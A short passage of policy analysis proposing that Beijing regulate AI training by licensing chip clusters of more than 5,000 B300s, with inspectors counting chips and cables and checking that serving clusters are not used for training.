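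Beijing could avoid much of the metering by limiting the size of clusters instead of training runs. If companies needed a licence to connect more than 5,000 B300s, inspectors could enforce the rule by counting chips and checking the cables between them. At 35 percent efficiency, a company with 5,000 B300s would need about 294 days for a run of 10^26 operations, which would give inspectors several chances to visit. The rule would also restrict companies that wanted larger clusters just for serving customers, so Beijing would have to license those clusters and check that nobody used them for training.
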